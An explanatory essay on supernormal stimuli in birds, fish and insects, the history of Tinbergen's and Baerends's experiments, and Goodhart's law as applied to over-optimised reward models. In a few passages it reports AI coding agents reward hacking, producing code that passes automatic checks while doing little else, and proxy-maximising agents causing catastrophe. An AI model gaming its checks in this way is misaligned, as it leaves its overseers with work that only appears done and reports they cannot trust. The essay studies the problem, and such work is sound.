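# Supernormal stimuli in animals and people, and the over-optimisation of learned reward models

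## What it means for a cue to fail at its extremes

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an input that draws a stronger response than the natural object the response evolved for. In the standard example, a bird offered its own egg and a much larger dummy picks the dummy and tries to sit on it, although it is too big to cover. Biologists have tested birds with dummy eggs since the 1930s. Gerard Baerends decorated about two hundred with different patterns for his work on gulls, and also made giant and square ones, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*.

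Psychologists have since applied the idea to people, often to what they eat, and AI researchers have found something that looks similar. They often train a model to produce outputs that score well with a reward model, a second network that has learned from human judgements which outputs people prefer. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the outputs get worse. A gull and a neural network have little in common physically, so comparing them requires terms that apply to both.

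The goal, written V, is what a choice ought to serve. For a nesting bird it is surviving offspring, for a person choosing food it is nutrition, and for an AI model it might be an answer people would approve of on reflection. Nobody needs to have the goal in mind. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a peahen may choose mates as if to maximise her offspring's fitness without representing that aim. The proxy, or cue, written U, is the measurable feature that stands in for the goal, such as egg size, sweetness or a reward model's score. The receiver is the animal, person or model that judges an input by the proxy.

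Receivers use proxies because they have little choice. A bird, for example, cannot inspect the chick that an egg will become. John and colleagues give three reasons why the use of proxies is so general: the goal is often impossible to observe directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing between options means ranking them on a single scale. Any proxy can reflect only a finite set of conditions, which are those an organism's ancestors lived in or those in an AI system's training.

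The natural range is the finite set of inputs a receiver met while evolution, learning or training was shaping its response. To test how the receiver responds outside that range, an experimenter varies one feature of the input, holds the rest fixed, and plots the strength of the response. The resulting curve is called the response gradient. A bird whose gradient sloped the wrong way within the natural range would have left fewer offspring. These processes have not corrected the gradient beyond the range, so it may keep rising, level off or drop.

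### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

A version of this problem also occurs in economic policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The later and better-known wording, popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

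John and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a bounty on rats. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered the public one cent for every rat tail. Residents handed in thousands. People then noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for their tails. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

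In 2017, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple formal model. In regressional failure, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, so the selected option's true value tends to be lower than its score. In causal failure, someone raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher improves a class's marks by rewriting them. In adversarial failure, another party exploits the proxy for its own aims, as Hanoi's rat breeders did.

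Extremal failure is the kind most relevant to supernormal stimuli. It occurs when selecting for very high values of the proxy U leads to cases unlike those in which its link to the goal V originally held, and in these new cases U no longer tracks V as it did. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen.

One way a cue can fail at its extremes is model insufficiency, where the receiver's rule is only an approximation that was good enough in the range where it formed. Suppose the true relation is V = U − 0.1U², and a receiver has met only values of U between 0 and 1. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.1, so "more U is better" is an excellent rule. But V peaks at 2.5 when U reaches 5, and falls back to zero by U = 10. The relation between U and V hasn't changed, but the receiver had never met values of U large enough for the squared term to matter.

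The other is a change of regime, where the relation differs from one region to another. Wind speed depends on height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer than above it, so even a rule that is perfect near the ground gives wrong speeds above the layer.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, a 2026 paper that applies the four kinds to AI coding agents, uses the term more loosely. It counts a failure as extremal whenever pushing the proxy past some threshold makes the true result worse, even if the proxy hasn't been pushed into an unfamiliar region. One of its examples is a set of 2,243 recorded runs in which the code satisfied an automatic check and did little else. The looser definition also makes the kinds hard to separate. The paper's extremal cases include tests that pass trivially, and its causal cases include tests that pass without the work that normally makes code correct,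 but the same test could easily fit both descriptions.

### A correlation with an edge

Garrabrant illustrates extremal failure geometrically, and adding numbers makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose U and V both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The best guess at V for a given U is then 0.8 times U, with a typical error of 0.6.

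If we now exclude every point more than 4 from the origin, U² + V² can never exceed 16. This limit could stand for anything that makes some combinations impossible, such as the strength of bone or the size of a budget. It removes only about three points in a thousand. The correlation among the remaining points is still about 0.79, and someone surveying an ordinary sample would have no reason to suspect a limit.

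| U | V on the trend line | Highest V allowed | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 3.46 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 3.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At U = 2 the edge is too far away to matter, and the expected V is 1.6, as the trend line predicts. At U = 3.9 the trend line predicts 3.1, but U² is already 15.21 and U² + V² cannot exceed 16, so V is at most the square root of 0.79, or about 0.89. The expected V peaks near U = 2.9 and then falls. A chooser who picks U = 3.9 gets a slightly lower V on average than one who picks U = 1, and a chooser who picks U = 4 gets a V of zero, the population average.

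This is why mild selection helps and extreme selection hurts. If you draw a few points and keep the one with the highest U, its V will probably be good too. If you draw enough points, the one you keep will come from the far right-hand edge, where U is so high that V cannot also be high.

Blind sampling would need a very large number of draws to reach the extremes where the cue fails, because only about one point in 200,000 has a U above 3.5, and fewer than one in a billion has a U above 3.9. An experimenter with plaster and paint can build the extreme case directly, and a training algorithm that adjusts its outputs step by step towards a higher score can also get there far faster than blind sampling would.

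Height, as a cue to basketball ability, is a rough real-life example. Taller people tend to be better at the game. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and died at 22. The trend among ordinary tall people was a poor guide to him because his height came from a pituitary disorder.

### Why this is more than regression to the mean

The table shows regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme true values, but regression alone would not make the highest scores a bad choice. Without the edge, the expected V at U = 3.9 is 3.12. Anyone who took the proxy at face value would be disappointed, but 3.12 would still be the best result available, because a higher U would always bring a higher expected V. Someone who faces only regression should therefore pick the highest score and expect a true value below it. With the edge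 in place, picking the highest score leads to the worst rows of the table.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general form of the harmless case. They treat the proxy U as the goal V plus an error, let the goal and the error follow normal distributions, and select only cases where U exceeds a threshold m. If the goal varies more than the error, the average V among the selected cases keeps growing in proportion to m. The multiplier is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and no covariance, the multiplier is two thirds, so a threshold of 9 yields an average V of about 6. As m rises, the correlation between U and V among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, which makes the proxy worse at ranking the top candidates. They call this outcome benign because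 stricter selection on the proxy still raises the average V.

In their other main result, the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than in a bell curve, and large errors tend to accompany small values of the goal. Tightening the selection now drives the average V down towards zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, a 2025 paper on the same question, explains the intuition that tighter selection leaves mostly cases with huge errors.

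The second model has nothing like a wall or a boundary layer, so we can't tell which mechanism is at work just from seeing that the goal declines under selection. Garrabrant's four kinds are useful labels, but Manheim and Garrabrant note that they often occur together.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a parallel result for AI agents, varying the agent's ability instead of the threshold. Unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will cause a catastrophe. But if the agent's abilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on the status quo, even with very little information about the true objective. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

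### Three questions for a claimed case

People have applied the word "superstimulus" to dummy eggs, soft drinks and many other things. Three questions help to distinguish these cases, and each requires different evidence.

To find out whether a response keeps rising outside the natural range, researchers must measure it at several values beyond that range. If a bird accepts a slightly large egg, that is weak evidence when the largest eggs of its own species are just as big. The response may also peak a short way beyond the range and then fall, in which case the receiver prefers a particular value and does not always prefer more.

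A strong response to a cue is no evidence of whether the goal, V, falls at the cue's extremes. V has to be measured separately, for example by chicks raised, health kept, or answers that people still endorse after checking, and the result has to be compared with a baseline. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which the goal is the total of two goods, x and y, but the proxy counts only x. Resources limit the goods so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20, and neither can drop below zero. Maximising x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, and a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. But if the second person first raises x alone until resources run out, the total climbs from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25. Whether the proxy failed in that case depends on whether the end is compared with the start or with the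 peak.

A plaster dummy egg won't hatch whatever its size, so an experiment in which a bird sits on a giant one doesn't show that the extreme size is why the cue failed to predict a chick.

Cases of extremal failure differ in whether selection for the proxy produced the extreme input. Garrabrant reserves the term Goodhart's law for cases where the proxy is large because someone is optimising for it. Conditions can also change for unrelated reasons and leave an old cue useless. His everyday example of extremal failure was the human taste for sugar, though readers disputed whether it fits. A biologist who makes a giant egg shows where a gull's preference would lead if such eggs existed, but the gull's preference did not produce the egg. Where buyers, mates or a training algorithm do the selecting, the preference helps to produce the extreme inputs. In Hanoi, for example, the bounty on rat tails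 made rats worth breeding. John and colleagues argue that such selection tilts the search towards exactly the conditions in which the proxy and the goal diverge.

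## Dummy eggs and red rods, 1937 to 1982

The earliest experiments on supernormal stimuli used nesting birds. In 1937, Otto Koehler and Anna Zagarus studied ringed plovers, small shorebirds whose eggs are light brown with darker brown spots. The plovers preferred white eggs with black spots, which had much stronger contrast than their own.

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who helped found ethology (the study of how animals behave in natural conditions), described this result in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). He added two findings of his own on oystercatchers, which are larger shorebirds. When an oystercatcher could choose between an egg of normal size, one as big as a herring gull's, and a dummy twice as long as a herring gull's, it usually chose the largest. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their normal clutch of three.

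The book gives these results in a few sentences, without counts of birds or trials, so they show only that some birds made these choices. The evidence from herring gulls is better, but understanding it requires knowing the theory that Tinbergen was testing.

### Sign stimuli and how they add up

Tinbergen believed that an animal's inborn responses depend on only a few features of whatever triggers them. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948), he called these features sign stimuli. His main example was the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose belly turns red in spring. He placed models in the territories of more than 20 males, which attacked models with a red belly much more intensely than models without one. How accurately the models were shaped made little difference. The ornithologist David Lack found something similar in robins, which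 attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz inferred from cases like these that each inborn response has its own innate releasing mechanism, a mechanism in the central nervous system that reacts to that response's sign stimuli and triggers the response. On this view, different features of an egg can trigger different responses in a gull. Tinbergen once gave a herring gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape, painted bright red. The bird repeatedly started to sit down, then broke off to peck at the egg. He concluded that the shape triggered the sitting and the colour triggered the pecking. If the gull managed to sit, it settled, because it was then responding to the feel of the egg instead of the sight of it.

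When several sign stimuli affect the same response, their effects add up. The ethologist Alfred Seitz found this in a cichlid fish in 1940, and Tinbergen translated his term for it as heterogeneous summation. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chase a paper model more often if it is dark, flutters and comes close. They rarely chase a white model that glides. Painting it dark increases the number of chases about as much as making it flutter, so one feature can make up for the lack of another.

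The animal's internal state enters the same sum, which can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a female stickleback responds to a courting male once the total reaches 8, and that her own readiness to mate contributes 5, his zigzag dance 4 and his red belly 3. The total is 12, so she still responds if red light hides the colour of his belly and reduces it to 9. An earlier researcher saw females mate in red light and concluded that the red belly had no function. Tinbergen compared this mistake to watching a one-legged gull survive for years and deciding that gulls have a leg too many. A less ready female who contributes only 3 would reach 10 with the red belly and 7 without it, so she would respond only if she could see the colour.

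Summation also suggests how to build a supernormal stimulus. If each feature adds to the response separately, the total doesn't depend on whether the whole still looks like an egg or a fish. An experimenter can exaggerate one feature at a time, and if the response keeps rising beyond that feature's natural value, the total will exceed the response to the natural object.

### The red patch and a correction that went missing

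A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. In his 1948 paper, Tinbergen relied on tests by Friedrich Goethe as evidence that the patch triggers the pecking. Goethe had offered four newborn chicks two stuffed heads, one with the patch painted yellow. Two of the chicks pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen thought the tests proved the point "beyond doubt", but he wanted to see other colours tried.

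Tinbergen ran that experiment himself, using cardboard heads whose yellow bills carried patches of various colours. His results, published in a Dutch magazine in 1948, were awkward because the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed his method, suspecting that the chicks had lost interest in the red-patched head because he had shown it more often than any other.

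*Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, a photo journal on Blipfoto, describes what he did next. He compared red and black again, showing each equally often, and this time the chicks preferred red. He used that result to work out a correction factor, which he applied to the original data to reduce the scores of the other colours. At first he explained this openly, but by the time of *The Study of Instinct* and *The Herring Gull's World* (1953) he no longer mentioned the correction and presented the finding as if it rested on unaltered data.

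The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his data sheets and cardboard models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls in a blog post that the material ended up with ten Cate, who compared it with the published accounts. In a 2009 essay, he traced how each retelling moved further from the data, including on when and how Tinbergen had done the experiment. He told an interviewer that each change was small but that together they made a large one.

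After some of ten Cate's students suggested repeating the work, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) did so in *Tinbergen revisited*, using replicas of the original heads. They ran the experiment in two ways. When they showed the red-patched head more often than the others, as Tinbergen had, red was not the chicks' favourite, and their interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed every head equally often, red came first and the ranking of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen described this second version in his later writings but never carried it out.

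Tinbergen was right about the chicks and about what had gone wrong, but his books reported a result that he had partly calculated. That result concerns which colour of patch chicks prefer on an otherwise normal bill, so it doesn't bear directly on the more famous claim that they prefer something quite unlike a bill.

### The red rod

That claim comes from Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck, who reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. *Why seagulls have a red dot on their bill*, a newspaper column by a wildlife refuge biologist (Morton, 2018), says the rod received 26 per cent more pecks than a realistic plaster head. The column does not give the number of chicks, and Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically.

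In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested a close relative of the herring gull on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. She hatched the eggs in an incubator so that the chicks had never seen a parent, and tested them within about two days of hatching. Each chick saw each object once, in random order. In three experiments the objects included both the rod and a cardboard head in profile.

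| Other objects in the experiment | Chicks | Pecks at head in 30 s | Pecks at rod in 30 s | Advantage of rod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head seen from below | 31 | 17.13 | 21.74 | 27% |
| Four heads, each with one feature of the rod | 22 | 10.41 | 20.91 | 101% |
| Four heads, each with three features of the rod | 22 | 20.09 | 21.95 | 9%, not significant |

The first row comes very close to the 26 per cent figure, but the other two show that this is partly luck. Pecking at the rod barely changed between experiments, while pecking at the same ordinary head almost doubled from the second to the third. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in the third experiment had seen so many attractive objects that they pecked more at everything. If so, the rod's advantage over a head depends on what else a chick has just seen, much as the ranking of the red patch depended on how often Tinbergen showed it.

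Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled the bill as a newly hatched chick sees it. A chick crouching in the nest looks up at the bill, which from below looks narrow, with a long red patch. The first experiment in the table tested this idea, and the chicks pecked no more at a head seen from below (16.23 pecks) than at one seen from the side. But only about 11 per cent of their pecks at the head seen from below missed the red patch, compared with 19 per cent for the head in profile, where the eye drew many of the stray pecks.

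The second experiment added the rod's features to the ordinary head one at a time. Doubling the length of the bill raised the count from 10.41 to 11.05 pecks, and thinning it raised the count only to 10.50. Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. A red bill with a yellow patch drew 13.94 pecks, and three white stripes across the patch drew 17.09. Ross-Smith calculated that the four gains add up to 10.95. The complete rod's gain over the head was 10.50, which is almost exactly what heterogeneous summation predicts. However, the standard error she gives for each difference, 1.44 pecks, implies a standard error of nearly 4 pecks for the comparison between the sum and the rod, so a substantial departure from simple addition could have gone unnoticed.

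The features' effects were certainly not additive in the third experiment. A long, thin, red head without stripes had three of the rod's four features, but it drew 14.05 pecks, significantly fewer than the ordinary head. A head with every feature except thinness did as well as the rod. Ross-Smith thinks the chicks reach a ceiling once a few of the features are present.

Experiments with domestic chicks give another reason for caution about summation. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024), newly hatched chicks could approach either one large square or five small ones with the same total area. When all the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went first to the large one. When all were yellow, more chicks went first to the small ones. If size added a fixed amount to an object's attraction,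 the colour shared by both options would not have affected the choice.

The white stripes also make it unclear what the rod exaggerates. They were its strongest feature by a wide margin, yet no herring gull or lesser black-backed gull has white stripes on its bill. In separate tests, Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a forked card with one plain red arm and one striped arm. When the stripes were 1 mm wide, the chicks pecked the striped arm 13.6 times on average and the plain arm once. She suspects that chicks are looking for food, since the ragworms and other soft prey their parents bring are often reddish, thin and segmented. This fits an older study of ring-billed gulls, in which chicks called when they faced model heads, as they do near a parent, but pecked at rods in near silence. If the chicks take the rod for a worm, it is a poor example of an exaggerated bill, but it may still exaggerate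 the features of a worm. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

### Preferences with a peak and one without

Ross-Smith also tested how the rod's thickness affected pecking, using 54 chicks taken from nests. They pecked 13.3 times in 30 seconds at a rod 1 mm thick, 18.6 times at 3 mm and at 4.5 mm, and 15.7 times at 12 mm, so the response peaked at intermediate thicknesses. By contrast, when the size of the red spot on a normal bill varied, chicks pecked less at small spots but about equally at medium and large ones, both of which occur on wild gulls.

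The German zoologist Dietrich Magnus found a response with no such peak in the silver-washed fritillary, an orange woodland butterfly. Males chase females in flight, attracted by the flashing of their orange wings as they beat. In work published in 1958, Magnus replaced the female with a striped rotating cylinder, which let him raise the rate of flashing far above that of any wingbeat. The males' response kept rising with the rate until the flashes came too fast for their eyes to separate. This is the clearest case among the early experiments of a response that rises through the whole range an animal can perceive.

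### Twelve seasons of herring gull eggs

Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen's, and his group at Groningen did the most thorough work on eggs. According to Ruwet (1999), *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, they studied herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 to test in the field whether ideas such as the innate releasing mechanism were sound. Baerends and Drent (1982) published the results on eggs as *The Herring Gull and its Egg*.

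A nesting gull that finds an egg just outside its nest rolls it back in with its bill. The researchers offered a bird two dummies at a time and recorded which one it retrieved. They chose each new pair based on the bird's earlier choices, a procedure they called "playing chess with the gulls", and used the results to rank many dummies. Juan Delius, a psychologist who reviewed *The Herring Gull and its Egg* in 1984, accepted their case for using this procedure instead of mass screening. But he complained that the book never explained the procedure clearly enough for anyone else to use it, and that the sample protocols looked rather arbitrary.

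Size had the most striking effect. The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a real egg, or from an eighth to eight times its volume if the proportions were the same. The larger the dummy, the more likely a gull was to retrieve it. The gulls also had a weaker preference for eggs of normal size. After watching the birds, Baerends and his colleagues attributed this preference to fear of the largest dummies.

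If the fear explanation is correct, gulls' preference keeps increasing with egg size across the tested range, but a separate fear of large, strange objects partly masks it. If it is wrong, gulls have some preference for an egg like their own, but larger size outweighs it. Both explanations would produce the same pattern of retrievals, so only evidence from outside the retrieval tests, such as signs of alarm in the birds, can favour one over the other.

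The gulls were less particular about shape. They slightly preferred well-proportioned dummies to ones that were a little too long or too broad, unless greater size made up for the difference. Cylinders and prisms were less attractive still, but gulls retrieved them and sat on them. Colour and speckling had clear effects. Green was the most attractive background, followed by brown, yellow, blue and red, although brown is the most common colour of real herring gull eggs. A lighter background made a dummy more attractive, as did darker, smaller and more numerous speckles.

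These colour results conflict with those from 1937, when Tinbergen and a colleague found blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally effective and only red eggs worse. According to the University of Groningen's account of Baerends's work, too, colour hardly interests gulls. Summation may explain the difference. If an egg's shape and size already carry the response over its threshold, changing the colour may have no visible effect, but a choice between two acceptable eggs can reveal a small preference. Both sets of results show red to be the worst colour. Adult herring gulls reject red eggs, even though their chicks seek out red patches.

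When Baerends's group varied size, shape, colour and speckling together, each feature seemed to contribute separately to a dummy's chance of being retrieved. They then combined the best values in a dummy that was 50% larger than a real egg, normally proportioned, green, and densely covered with dark speckles. Gulls clearly preferred it to real gull eggs. This is stronger evidence than a preference for one dummy over another, because the standard dummies, painted to imitate natural eggs, were less effective than real ones. Gulls preferred the combined dummy even though the imitations lacked something that appealed to them in real eggs. Delius noted that the book never adequately explains what was missing. He also regretted that the researchers had not matched their paints to the colour scale they used for real eggs, so nobody can say exactly how much the preferred green differed from the colour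 of a natural shell.

### Why the innate releasing mechanism lost its appeal

Baerends and his colleagues rejected the innate releasing mechanism as an explanation of these preferences. Their results, and others from the same decades, show why ethologists largely gave up the concept.

The theory had assumed that the mechanism closely fits its object. Tinbergen had described a specialised signal, such as the stickleback's red belly, as a kind of materialised copy of the mechanism that responds to it. If the mechanism for eggs fitted as closely, a gull should respond most to its own egg. But the combination of size and colour that herring gulls preferred when retrieving and brooding eggs differed from their own eggs in both. Delius pointed out that herring gulls, unlike some other birds, are under no evolutionary pressure to recognise their eggs precisely, and he was surprised that such arbitrary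 preferences were so definite.

The theory also sharply distinguished inborn responses, which need only a few sign stimuli, from learned ones, which depend on the whole situation. Tinbergen himself had reported a case that made this distinction less clear, because experience had changed an inborn response. A male cichlid that Seitz reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males reared with others courted only live females. Herring gulls that had sat on a peculiar dummy egg also learned to prefer dummies of that kind, unless this went against one of their strong spontaneous preferences.

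Evidence on whether each response has its own mechanism was mixed. The Groningen group found that the favoured combination of egg features was largely specific to incubation, which supported separate mechanisms, but colour preferences in chicks did not support them. Delius and Thompson (1970), in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, let groups of 15 to 25 chicks walk towards one of two lit panels. The chicks favoured red over green, as they do when begging for food, even though a parent's red patch is hardly visible from a distance. Dimming the red light barely changed its appeal, but the appeal of green and white light varied markedly with brightness. The gull's eye is most sensitive to green, so the preference for red must arise between the eye and the behaviour. Delius and Thompson proposed amplifying links of different strengths for each colour, and inhibition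 from the cells that see in dim light.

A proposal of that kind predicts how the response will change with brightness, so it can be wrong in detail. The concept of an innate releasing mechanism allowed few such predictions. It described which features an animal responds to and which it ignores, but not how the response would change if a feature took an untested value. Delius thought the Groningen group's own replacement was rather plain, though closer to reality than earlier ideas. Research on learning produced more successful accounts of why gradients extend past the natural range.

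### Cuckoo calls that put parents off

The best-known supernormal stimulus in nature is the begging of a young cuckoo. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick gets rid of the host's young and then demands as much food as a whole brood. One cuckoo chick's calls stimulate Eurasian reed warbler parents as strongly as those of a whole warbler brood. Recorded cuckoo calls also make red-winged blackbirds bring more food.

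In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025), Tian, Han and colleagues expected the same of barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. At their site in north-eastern China, cuckoos had laid in 62 of 373 nests of the Oriental reed warbler, the usual local host, and in none of 349 swallow nests in an earlier survey. The researchers fixed a loudspeaker within 30 cm of a swallow nest and counted the parents' feeding visits during an hour each of silence, swallow nestlings' calls, and calls from cuckoos raised by reed warblers. They did this at 17 nests in 2019 and 28 in 2021. In 2023 they used 43 to 48 nests per treatment and added the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

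Male swallows made fewer feeding visits to their young during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females made fewer visits only when they heard the cuckoos that reed warblers had raised.

Some features of the design weaken the result. The cuckoo recordings played at about 62 and 59 decibels and the swallow recordings at about 66, so loudness might explain why cuckoo calls were less effective than swallow calls. It would not explain why males fed less than they did in silence. But the silent hour always came first, so the parents may have slowed down as the day's tests went on. The researchers did allow for playback order in their analysis of the males. The calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from one bird, which was older than the other nestlings and was recorded on a phone.

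The cuckoo calls from reed warbler nests were collected at ten nests, and both sexes show the drop with these calls. Tian and colleagues conclude that the cuckoo's call is adapted to its usual hosts and is not a universal signal. The same sound can therefore be supernormal for one receiver and off-putting for another, so experimenters have to test its effect on each species.

### Which findings are solid

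The herring gull's preference for oversized eggs is the most secure of these results. It rests on many seasons of choice tests with dummies both smaller and larger than real eggs, and on a dummy combining several features that gulls preferred to a real egg. It is still uncertain whether fear accounts for the pull towards normal size, and whether the effects of the features add up as neatly as Baerends's group thought.

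Gull chicks' attraction to the banded red rod is also real. Ross-Smith found it in a second species, in chicks with no experience of a parent, and in two of her three comparisons the difference between the rod and a head was far too large to be chance. The figure of 26 per cent deserves little weight as a measure of the attraction's strength, and the rod may appeal to chicks because it looks like food. A replication in which chicks saw every colour equally often supported Tinbergen's claim about the red patch. The plover and oystercatcher results agree with the gull work but add little because they lack counts of birds.

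## Why responses peak beyond the natural range: explanations from 1959 to 2003

Psychologists who trained animals in laboratories had a way to predict responses to untested values of a feature such as colour. An animal rewarded for responding to one stimulus also responds to similar ones, usually less strongly the more they differ, which the psychologists called generalisation. In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed that rewarding a stimulus creates a tendency to respond that follows a bell-shaped curve, highest at that stimulus, and that an unrewarded stimulus creates a similar curve for the tendency not to respond. In his theory, the animal's response depends on the first curve minus the second.

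### Hanson's pigeons and Spence's subtraction

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from an experiment Harley Hanson published in 1959, which the psychologist John Staddon describes in a textbook chapter. Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a coloured key. Birds that earned food at a green light of 550 nanometres, and saw no other colour in training, later pecked most at 550. A second group earned food at the same green light but also saw a greenish-yellow light of 570 nanometres, which never brought food. These birds later pecked most at about 540, although that colour had never brought food either.

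This displacement away from the unrewarded stimulus is called peak shift, and it has a limit. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, point out that when the unrewarded light was 560 nanometres, the birds strongly preferred 540 over 550, but their pecking dropped sharply by 530.

Spence's subtraction produces a shift of this kind. Suppose the rewarded curve has a height of 1 and is centred on 550 nanometres, and the unrewarded curve has half that height and is centred on 560 nanometres. If both have a standard deviation of 15 nanometres, the net response at wavelength x is exp(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.5 exp(−(x − 560)²/450).

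| Wavelength (nm) | Rewarded curve | Unrewarded curve | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 545 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 570 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The net response peaks near 545, a colour that was never rewarded. Moving from 550 to 545 lowers the rewarded curve by only 0.05, because it is nearly flat around its top, but lowers the unrewarded curve by 0.10, because it is steep there. Further from 550, the rewarded curve falls quickly, and by 530 the net response is about half its peak.

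Ghirlanda and Enquist report in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* that Hanson's peak moved further from 550 when the unrewarded colour was closer to 550. The subtraction doesn't reproduce this with the unrewarded curve fixed at half height, because the peak stays between 545 and 547 whether the unrewarded colour is 555, 560 or 570. But if training continues until the bird ignores the unrewarded colour completely, the unrewarded curve must cancel the rewarded one at that colour, so a closer colour needs a taller unrewarded curve. The peaks then fall at about 539, 542 and 547, in the order Hanson found.

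In *Generalization of color by chickens*, domestic chicks showed the opposite pattern, with a smaller shift after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one. Incomplete learning might explain this, since moving the unrewarded colour from 560 to 555 in the half-height version also makes the shift slightly smaller.

Spence's theory also implies that the effects of unrewarded stimuli on both sides of a rewarded one should cancel out and leave no shift. *When time matters*, a 2026 paper that still treats Spence's theory as the standard account, cites an experiment on people that found no shift. The theory further implies a trough in responding just beyond the unrewarded stimulus. Pigeons normally peck too little in that region for a trough to be visible, so in 1965 Norman Guttman first rewarded his birds at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nanometres, which raised their pecking across the whole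 range. The trough appeared after he had trained them to tell 550 from 560 nanometres.

Other results fit the subtraction account less well. Subtracting a curve can only lower the response, but Hanson's birds pecked more at 550 nm after discrimination training than birds that had seen only 550 nm. Staddon's explanation is that pecking competes for time with whatever else a bird does while no food is due. The unrewarded light prompts those other activities, and the rewarded light prompts them a little too because it looks similar. A colour further from the unrewarded one prompts them less, leaving more time for pecking.

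Adding curves together also works badly. Two of the rewarded curves above, centred 10 nanometres apart, would add up to almost double height midway between them. Pigeons rewarded at two colours 10 nanometres apart responded most at a colour in between, but only slightly more than usual. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* fitted a rewarded and an unrewarded curve to ants' responses to odours, with large errors. Bumblebees in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* showed only a weak shift, visiting a novel colour about as often as the rewarded one.

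Recent modelling still uses Spence's two bell curves and subtracts one from the other. A 2020 review, *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, places the curves on a map of colours in the brain's cortex, where the rewarded colour produces a positive curve and the unrewarded colour a negative one. This map is a possible location for the subtraction.

### Errors on one side only

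Gulls inherit their preference for large eggs rather than learning it from an experimenter who rewards one egg and not another. Peak shift can therefore explain the preference only if natural selection takes the place of training. Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that the explanation depends on which mistakes an animal can make in nature.

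Suppose a gull's eggs are all between 65 and 75 millimetres long, and the objects it might mistake for a good egg are nearly always smaller. A gull that readily retrieves a 50-millimetre object wastes effort, so selection favours a response that rises steeply between 50 and 65 millimetres. But there are no 100-millimetre objects to retrieve, so a gull whose response would keep rising to that length leaves as many offspring as one whose response would collapse, and selection favours neither.

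The argument explains why nothing prevents the response from rising, but not why it should rise rather than level off. Perhaps a slight preference for larger eggs is useful within the natural range, and stopping it at 75 millimetres would require an extra mechanism that no bird has needed. Similarly, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, write that supernormal preferences can evolve if, under natural conditions, the benefit of choosing something slightly exaggerated outweighs the harm of choosing something too exaggerated.

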